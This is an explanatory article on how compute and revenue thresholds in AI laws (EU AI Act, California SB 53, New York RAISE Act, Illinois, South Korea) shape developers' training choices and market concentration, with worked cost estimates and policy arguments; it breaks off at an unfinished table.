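# How thresholds in AI regulation affect developers' choices and market concentration

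## Thresholds in AI law

A regulatory threshold is the value of a measured quantity above which a legal duty applies. Employment law often sets thresholds by headcount, banking law by assets and merger law by the size of the deal. Governments that have legislated for the most capable AI models since 2024 have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, and American states have added the developer's annual revenue. Depending on the law, companies above the threshold must test their models, publish safety documents or report serious accidents, while other companies have fewer duties or none. Illinois will also require companies above its threshold to pay for an outside audit.

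Thresholds spare small firms and university laboratories the cost of rules that lawmakers wrote for a few very large developers. But any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it and raises costs for only some competitors. Economists have measured both effects in older fields of law. The AI laws are so new that there is still much more argument than evidence about them.

### A developer close to the line

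Take a company that is planning a language model for sale in the European Union, where extra duties begin once training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps that go into training a model. (Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. The laws count a total.)

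Nobody counts the steps one by one. For the usual kind of language model, developers estimate them:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes a prediction, and about four more occur when the training software works out how to correct the parameter. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend it for large dense models.

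Suppose a company decides to train a model with 250 billion parameters on 6.5 trillion tokens. The training compute would be 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (6.5 × 10^12) = 9.75 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.5% below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another half a trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 5% above the threshold.

Some invented prices illustrate the choice. The extra tokens cost $2 million to train on and make the model worth $5 million more, so without the law the company would add them and gain $3 million. With the law, the larger run also requires evaluations, risk assessments, incident reporting and security work, which cost $10 million. Adding the tokens would now lose the company $7 million, so it stops at 6.5 trillion. A competitor that expects $100 million of profit from a run five times as large pays the $10 million and goes ahead.

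The general condition is short. Let V(C) be the profit a developer expects from a model with training compute C, before any cost of regulation. Let C* be the amount of compute it would choose if there were no law, T the threshold, and F the cost of the duties that start there. If C* lies above T, the developer crosses only when

V(C*) − V(T) > F.

A developer whose C* is barely above T will stay at T even if F is modest, because the left side is close to zero. If C* is many times T, the left side is large and the same F does not change the training run.

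Economists call this kind of threshold a notch. A firm's total cost jumps at a notch, so crossing it by even a little is expensive. An ordinary income-tax bracket is gentler, since the higher rate applies only to income above the bracket's threshold. Where many firms face the same notch and some can adjust, economists look for bunching, an excess of firms just below the threshold and too few just above it. Bunching alone does not show how firms stayed below the threshold. Some may have built less, while others may have built the same thing but reported a smaller number or moved part of the work somewhere the law does not count it.

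The $10 million in the example is a fixed compliance cost, one that does not grow with the size of the firm. Actual duties combine fixed and variable costs. A safety framework takes about as much work to draft at a company of 200 people as at one of 20,000, whereas the cost of testing rises with the number of models a company releases. People who care about competition worry about the fixed costs because they take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Ten million dollars is 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.01% for a company with sales of $100 billion.

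Fixed costs tend to raise market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or users, because these costs weigh most on the smallest firm that has to pay them. A threshold can relieve that firm by exempting it, provided the firm does not stop growing to stay exempt.

### Which operations count

Developers commonly estimate compute in one of two ways. They can use the formula above, or they can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, give about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Whatever the method, the Commission accepts an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. For the company at 9.75 × 10^24, that margin is about twelve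 times the distance to the threshold.

Deciding which compute to count is harder. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. They should also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute used to generate all 100. The total excludes safety testing and failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

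Developers who use distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, need not count the compute used to train the larger model. They must, however, count the compute used to generate private data from it for this purpose. A distilled model can therefore get much of its ability from a model far above the threshold while its own compute total stays low.

California's shorter definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. New York's legislators copied it word for word. None of these laws counts inference compute, the operations a trained model uses to answer queries, although many recent models give better answers when they use more of it.

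### The lines now in force or on the way

A covered developer is a company whose models and size bring it under a given law or proposal. The main laws that define one by a threshold are these:

| Law | Measured quantity | Duties that begin at the line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Training compute above 10^23 FLOP, in a model that generates language, or images or video from text (an indicator only) | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
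| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluation; assessment and mitigation of risks; incident reports; cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53: frontier developers | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
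| California SB 53: large frontier developers | As above, plus revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Published safety framework, including risks from the developer's own use of its models | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: frontier developers | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act: large frontier developers | As above, plus revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Published safety framework; regular summaries of internal-use risk; registration; a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |
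| Illinois SB 315 | "Large frontier developer", on the California and New York pattern | Published safety framework; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP (figure from the draft decree) | Risk-management plan; user protection; reporting | 22 January 2026; fines from 22 January 2027 |

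The European thresholds are the lowest and the least rigid. The 10^23 FLOP figure is only a guide to whether a model is "general-purpose". A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 can be. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

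At 10^25 the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Both powers make the threshold less sharp, since a developer at 9.75 × 10^24 cannot be sure of avoiding the extra duties and one at 1.05 × 10^25 has some chance of escaping them. If the presumption stands, the provider takes on the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which range from adversarial testing to the physical security of the model's infrastructure. Open-source developers have more to lose at the threshold than others, because they also lose the documentation exemptions that apply below it.

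Chapter V of the Act, which contains these duties, has applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Earlier that year, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment did not change the 10^25 threshold, which still appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a page that follows the consolidated text of July 2026.

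California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The hypothetical 250-billion-parameter model would need about 67 trillion training tokens to reach it. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, divides developers above the threshold by revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only those with higher revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

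The revenue test counts the combined revenue of all companies under common control, so a technology group cannot stay under the threshold by housing its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which gives a fast-growing startup some months of lighter duties after its sales pass $500 million. A company with no model above the 10^26 compute threshold has no duties under either tier, however large its revenue, because the compute test comes first.

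New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment that replaced this test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

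Under the same bill, all frontier developers in New York must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but only the large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so. In practice, most of New York's notch is therefore at the $500 million revenue threshold, and crossing the compute threshold alone carries little financial risk. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state opened the portal for these filings in November 2026.

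Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that has the same penalties as New York's. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes it as "modeled substantially" on the other two. Illinois is the only state that requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). That requirement starts in January 2028, according to *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026). An annual audit is close to a pure fixed cost, and Illinois imposes it only on large developers.

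The penalties roughly indicate how much each threshold matters to developers. A company with $500 million in revenue can be fined up to 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation in New York or Illinois, while the maximum in Europe is at least 3%. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. According to AlgeriaTech, the government will not impose any fines before 22 January 2027, though it can already order a company to correct a fault or suspend a service. A fine as small as South Korea's hardly matters compared with the cost of compliance and the risk of losing access to the market.

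The Korean threshold is also the least certain of the set. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes the 10^26 figure from the science ministry's notice of a draft decree. The ministry said in December 2025 that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) described the safety duties for high-performance AI as starting on 22 January. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes a signed decree that omits the safety provisions announced during drafting. The Act itself provides for the duties, so the doubt is about the 10^26 figure, which most accounts treat as the working threshold.

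### Where the numbers came from

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and about their safety tests on it. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition. No model known at the time had reached 10^26. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's legislators had already used the number in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53 repeats the order's phrase about integer or floating-point operations almost exactly. New York took its wording from California. South Korea's officials considered the American figure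 when they chose theirs.

European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was just below the compute used to train the most advanced systems of the day. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's official statement of reasons, calls it an "initial threshold" and provides for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve.

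The Commission based the 10^23 figure on the compute used to train models with about a billion parameters, the minimum size that another recital suggests for a general-purpose model. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a different value in its public consultation, and changed it after dropping several models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

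Two of the three compute figures reflect the compute used to train the most advanced models of late 2023, or those about to follow. The third reflects the compute typically used to train a small commercial model. None is based on a measurement of the point at which models become dangerous. California's lawmakers meant the $500 million figure to identify "well-resourced" developers, the term used in the California Department of Technology's summary of the statute.

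### The disputed questions

People who accept that AI law needs a threshold still disagree about what it should measure. Developers can estimate training compute before a model exists, but compute is a proxy for the model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, warns that the link between the two has weakened. A revenue threshold reflects a developer's ability to pay for compliance but misses a rich laboratory that has nothing on sale. A capability threshold, which depends on how well a model performs on specified tests, comes closer to measuring the danger, but someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law applies.

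Firms may not always choose to stay below the threshold. The hypothetical company that stopped at 9.75 × 10^24 FLOP had a clear reason to do so, but only under the prices assumed in the example. A real developer might find that a slightly larger model is worth far more than the duties cost. Or it might keep its training run small and make up for the missing performance with distillation or inference compute.

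A threshold can either reduce or increase market concentration, so it is hard to tell who gains from it. An exemption saves a small developer money, but it may also encourage the developer to stay below the threshold, or to sell to a larger company rather than cross it alone. Large developers might welcome rules that they can easily afford to follow and their nearest challengers cannot.

The last dispute is over how to keep the threshold current. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself through a delegated act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, in a yearly review whose first report is due by 1 January 2027. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany pressed for a higher European figure in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies.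 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026, with tens of models about to pass 10^25, the Commission had still not committed to a decision. One proposed remedy is a relative threshold, defined by distance from the leading models so that it moves when they do. A developer planning a training run would then need to guess how far its competitors will have advanced by the time the run finishes.

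## The case for training-compute thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly concede that training compute is only a rough guide to danger. They argue that regulators need an easy way to pick a few models out of hundreds to examine closely, and that compute is the best measure available for this. Heim and Koessler (2024) make this case in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same position in a law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

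### How well compute tracks capability

The argument starts from scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute tended to have lower loss. Lower-loss models also tend to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

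The case for compute thresholds relies on compute correlating with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler accept that all three correlations are imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Capability sometimes jumps while loss falls smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, for example, and Pistillo and colleagues place a sudden improvement at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves.

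Improvements made after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, further weaken the link between compute and capability. Fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much. A year later, Heim co-authored the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. By then, the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues write that they probably would not have expected this a year earlier, but they still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

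Supporters also think compute is hard to manipulate. With the same algorithms, a developer that cuts its training compute gets a weaker model, whereas it could train a strong model to do badly on a known test. (Distillation and extra inference compute offer partial ways round this.)

### Estimates before training, checks after it

A large training run takes months of planning. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, a developer knows whether the model will exceed the threshold. By then it has settled the model's design, the quantity of data and the number of chips. The developer can therefore budget for its legal duties and protect the model against theft during training. It can test the model's capabilities only after paying for the training run.

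After training, a regulator can check a developer's reported compute by comparing an estimate based on parameters and tokens with one based on chip use. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Across 23 models, the parameter-based and chip-based estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues want developers to submit both estimates, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Cloud companies could also help check the figure, since they bill by the chip-hour and need not see the model or its data.

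Outsiders can make rougher estimates of training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, infers undisclosed compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 its list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that were probably below that level but that it could not rule out. Estimates this coarse might expose a developer that hid a training run ten times the threshold, but would not expose one that was 20% over.

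Enforcement has other gaps. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, some developers are closely tied to their cloud provider, and a company that falsified both estimates consistently would pass the comparison. But *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that large-scale fraud is unlikely because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

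### What a training run costs

Compute at the level of these thresholds is expensive enough, supporters say, that small developers and academics fall outside without a separate exemption. A calculation from March 2024 by a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, gives the scale. Clark assumed Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour:

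operations per chip-hour = 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18

chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million

cost ≈ 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth of that. Clark then added 50% for bugs and hardware failures. Rents have risen since: IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), in an October 2026 update, quotes an index price of $2.82 an hour. With the other assumptions unchanged, the costs are:

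| Assumptions | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 an hour, no failures | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| $2.00 an hour, plus 50% for failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| $2.82 an hour, no failures | $9.8 million | $98 million |
| $2.82 an hour, plus 50% for failures | $14.7 million | $147 million |
| $2.82 an hour, no failures, 16-bit arithmetic | $19.8 million | $198 million |

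The last row is higher because the H100 runs at about half the speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

All of these figures leave out salaries and experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. At those shares, a company whose only final run cost $98 million would spend between $430 million and $1 billion on R&D compute, and one whose only final run cost $9.8 million would spend between $43 million and $100 million.

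The claim holds up well for universities. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, none of them a university. New York's exemption for academic research can't matter much, because a training run at the state's threshold costs around $100 million.

For startups, the claim depends on which threshold a law uses. A compliance bill of $10 million would roughly match the compute cost of a training run at 10^25 FLOP but add only about a tenth to the cost of one at 10^26. Clark predicted that the European threshold would catch more companies than regulators expected, and the 12 developers include Mistral and Inflection, both startups when they trained their models. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the same complaint about a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs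 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Leading models now use about 100 times that much training compute.

Falling prices weaken the claim further, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. They cite an estimate that the computing power machine-learning chips provide per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run that costs $98 million today would cost about $10 million in seven years. A threshold of 10^26 would then exempt only the developers that a threshold of 10^25 exempts now.

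Prices do not fall steadily, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described customers in spring 2026 competing to pay $14 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200 chips on Amazon's cloud. Rents for a given chip rise and fall with demand, but the long-run decline in prices comes mostly from better chips, so a shortage probably only delays the problem.

California's vetoed SB 1047 partly accounted for falling compute prices. It would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million at prices when training began. If prices halve, a developer can use twice as much compute for the same $100 million. At October 2026 rental prices, a trouble-free training run just above 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic would have been exempt because it would have cost about $2 million less than the threshold.

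### A filter or a full test

Compute is a crude measure, but how much that matters depends on what the law requires above the threshold. Heim and Koessler propose that crude measures should trigger cheap, reversible duties, and that costly or permanent duties should rest on better evidence. Under their scheme, a developer above the compute threshold notifies the regulator, tests its model and assesses the risks. The results determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as tight security around the model's parameters, can start at the threshold if the developer is allowed to drop them once tests show little danger. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call compute "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

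The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does.

A law that used compute as the sole basis for heavy duties might require a licence, or a fixed set of safeguards, for every model above 10^26 FLOP regardless of test results. A developer with a large but harmless model would pay for safeguards indefinitely. Heim and Koessler generally oppose using compute this way, but accept it where the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies.

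Existing laws are mostly closer to the filter. In Europe, providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk, so harmless models can be exempted. The Act's duties to reduce risks and secure the model go beyond what Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to trigger, but they think codes of practice can solve this by matching the measures to test results. California gives developers no such right to contest, but its compute threshold alone triggers little more than reporting.

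A filter also has to select few enough models for the regulator to examine. Erben and colleagues would aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced. In 2025 they recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it twice a year. By Epoch AI's count, the 10^25 threshold already covered at least 33 models.

### Testing every model instead

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether a law should apply based on compute and cost rather than a system's actual risks. Transformer's essay argues that a regulator would still have to decide which models to test. Without a threshold, every developer would have to test whether its model could, for example, help an amateur build a biological weapon, just to learn whether the law applied. Large companies could afford this testing but many startups could not, so an approach meant to be more precise would protect the largest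 developers from competition.

Such testing is hard to do cheaply, and a small company could not determine whether its model has a given ability by running one quick benchmark. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no standard method, that testing a model for abilities related to biological weapons requires rare expertise and sensitive information, and that it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

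A compute threshold can reduce the total cost of evaluations by limiting them to the largest models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as above 10^25. If a thorough evaluation cost $500,000, a hypothetical figure, testing all 324 would cost $162 million, while testing only the 33 or so above 10^25 would cost about $16.5 million. At that price, a startup with $5 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on evaluating a single model.

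The argument supports a compute threshold over a rule with no filter, but it gives less reason to prefer compute to another filter, such as revenue or a short automated test that only suspicious models fail. Transformer argues that the alternatives it considers, including user numbers and money spent on a model, track performance less closely than compute does, and that many of them are known only after release, when the harm may already have happened. The claim that a compute threshold spares startups also assumes that lawmakers will keep raising it.

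### The objection that compute is a poor proxy

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk. Supporters of compute thresholds reply that a filter can be useful even if it measures risk badly, as long as it misses few dangerous models and costs little to apply. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than catching a harmless one, whose developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation.

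This trade-off can be put in a simple form. Let c be the cost of testing a model, p the chance that a model below the threshold is dangerous, and H the harm it would do if nobody tested it. If a test always finds the danger and the developer then prevents the harm, testing a model below the threshold is worth the cost only when

p × H > c.

If c is again $500,000 and H is $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, testing smaller models is worth the cost only if more than one in 2,000 of them is dangerous. If H is $1 trillion, as it might be for a pandemic, testing is worth the cost if more than one in two million is dangerous. Compute thresholds are meant for disasters of this kind, so the argument for them holds only if p is extremely small.

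The Transformer essay gives a reason to use training-compute thresholds for "anticipated" risks, meaning those from abilities that no model yet has. The most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new dangerous ability will probably appear first in one of those. A regulator could set the threshold just above the current generation and test the next one. If the tests found nothing, it could raise the threshold and repeat. A clean result for the largest models is also good evidence that smaller models built in the same way lack dangerous abilities.

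That reasoning is about the first appearance of an ability. Once tests find a dangerous ability in the largest models, smaller ones will probably acquire it as algorithms improve, and p starts to rise. Transformer leaves open whether regulators should then lower the threshold.

Specialised models are a bigger gap in compute thresholds. When researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it took under six hours to produce tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute that general-purpose models do. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a separate, lower threshold for biological models, such as the one in President Biden's order, makes sense. Data quality matters more than compute for such tools, and a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many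 developers.

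## The case for revenue, spending and user thresholds

Several proposals would set thresholds by a company's revenue, research spending or number of users instead of the compute used to train a model. Some supporters mainly want to exempt startups, and see revenue as the best sign of who can afford to comply. Others think that much of the risk lies in how a developer runs its laboratory, and that a law aimed at individual models would miss that risk.

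### Revenue as a sign of who can pay

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) favours revenue-based thresholds. Writing for the firm, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) point out in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that in most industries an expensive project implies a large company, as a costly building nearly always has a large developer behind it. A small AI company, however, may raise a lot of money and spend most of it on training because it has to match much bigger rivals. Thresholds based on compute or training cost therefore tend to treat the small company and its bigger rivals alike.

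They estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, so they expect a training-cost threshold of $100 million to catch many smaller developers. That follows only if the law counts the cost of the earlier research toward the threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 counted only the cost of the compute used to train the model.

Appenzeller and Perault are more convincing about whose costs to count. DeepSeek made one of its small models by generating about a million worked solutions with its own technology and using them to fine-tune Llama 70B, an open model from Meta. They estimate that the final run cost under $1,000. The research behind the worked solutions very likely cost millions, and all the related research at both companies probably cost close to $1 billion. Lawmakers who based a threshold on training cost would have to decide which of these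 costs to include, and the possible totals span a millionfold range. A startup that builds on another company's open model may not know what that company spent.

Revenue is easier to measure, since companies already keep accounts of their sales. It also comes late in a company's life, so a startup can train and release a model before the heavier duties begin. Appenzeller and Perault argue that by the time a startup has large sales, it can pay for lawyers and auditors.

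The firm has an obvious interest in a revenue threshold because it invests in startups, many of which would be exempt for years. Appenzeller and Perault also offer very high thresholds as possible models: $100 billion in revenue, from a Texas proposal, and a $550 billion cutoff, from a congressional bill on dominant online platforms. They reject a Colorado figure of $5 million as too low. But the Texas figure is 200 times California's threshold, and it would exempt a developer with $30 billion in sales, which could easily afford a safety framework and a yearly audit.

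Revenue can overstate or understate a developer's ability to pay for compliance. Appenzeller and Perault concede that a company with substantial sales may have little money left for compliance because training is so expensive. Conversely, a laboratory that has raised $3 billion can afford a large legal team even if it sells almost nothing. California's revenue threshold determines which developers have the heavier duties, but many of those duties still concern development and testing. Revenue thresholds therefore don't necessarily shift regulation from how companies develop AI to how people use it, although Appenzeller and Perault present them that way.

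### Spending and the developer's whole conduct

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as organisations, roughly as American law covers banks and insurers, because some of the most serious failures are not properties of any one model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might let two of its models work together that are fairly harmless apart, one a skilled autonomous agent and the other trained on dangerous biological data.

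Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banking with pharmaceuticals. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. They think AI is closer to banking, because developers keep changing their systems after release and must keep defending them against new attacks.

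Their sample clause would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute or combine the two measures. They think spending is a better trigger than training compute, partly because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. OpenAI released its o1 models around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The small version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by the bill. A sufficiently low spending threshold would have covered OpenAI and therefore all its models.

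The approach also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers often fine-tune or combine existing systems, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on everything they are training or running, with an extra report before any major decision.

A developer could try to split its research budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that such a scheme would be easy to spot with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A company that relabels some of its costs would be harder to spot, because their clause defines the research it covers partly by whether it aims to build models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A firm with a large software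 business would have some freedom to decide which engineers were working towards that aim.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less sure what to do about dangerous models from companies that spend little. If cheap models could help someone build a biological weapon, a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss them, and distillation makes this a serious gap. They think their approach would still be necessary in that case, since the most advanced developers would pose distinctive risks, but for the cheap models they write that "we do not have any very good answer".

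### Gross revenue or AI revenue

California's SB 53 originally had no revenue test, and in early July 2025 it applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 16 July, the committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the threshold was $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among the concessions to the bill's opponents, along with removing mandatory audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million figure therefore came at least partly from political bargaining.

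The September amendments also made the notch smaller. In the July version, a developer with $99 million in revenue had no duties and one with $101 million had all of them. The later version gives every developer above the compute threshold some light duties. The transparency report these developers publish can be little more than a web address, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a large enough model went from no duties to a few, while one with $300 million went from the full set to the same few.

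California counts gross revenue from every line of business. This is simple to check, but a supermarket chain that trains one large model would have the same duties as a specialist AI company. Counting only AI revenue would avoid that, but it would require deciding which sales come from AI. Chatbot subscriptions clearly do, but it is harder to say how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI when a language model writes some of the answers.

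Anthropic (2026) combined several of these measures in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals written in June mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

- they develop models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- they earn more than $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue", adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

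The proposed duties are heavier than California's. They include a risk report at least every six months, regular assessment by an independent evaluator and a security programme for the whole development environment. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

David Sacks criticised the same compute level as too low, but under this proposal coverage depends mostly on the financial tests. A company whose only final run was at 10^25 FLOP would probably spend far less than $1 billion on research compute, so it would normally be covered only if it had large AI sales. Anthropic is a leading developer, so it was proposing duties for itself and its main rivals while exempting many smaller competitors. It had also supported SB 53.

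### Three companies under the rules

Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of measure matters. Alder is a well-funded lab with few sales, Birch sells AI software, and Cedar is a retailer with a small AI unit.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
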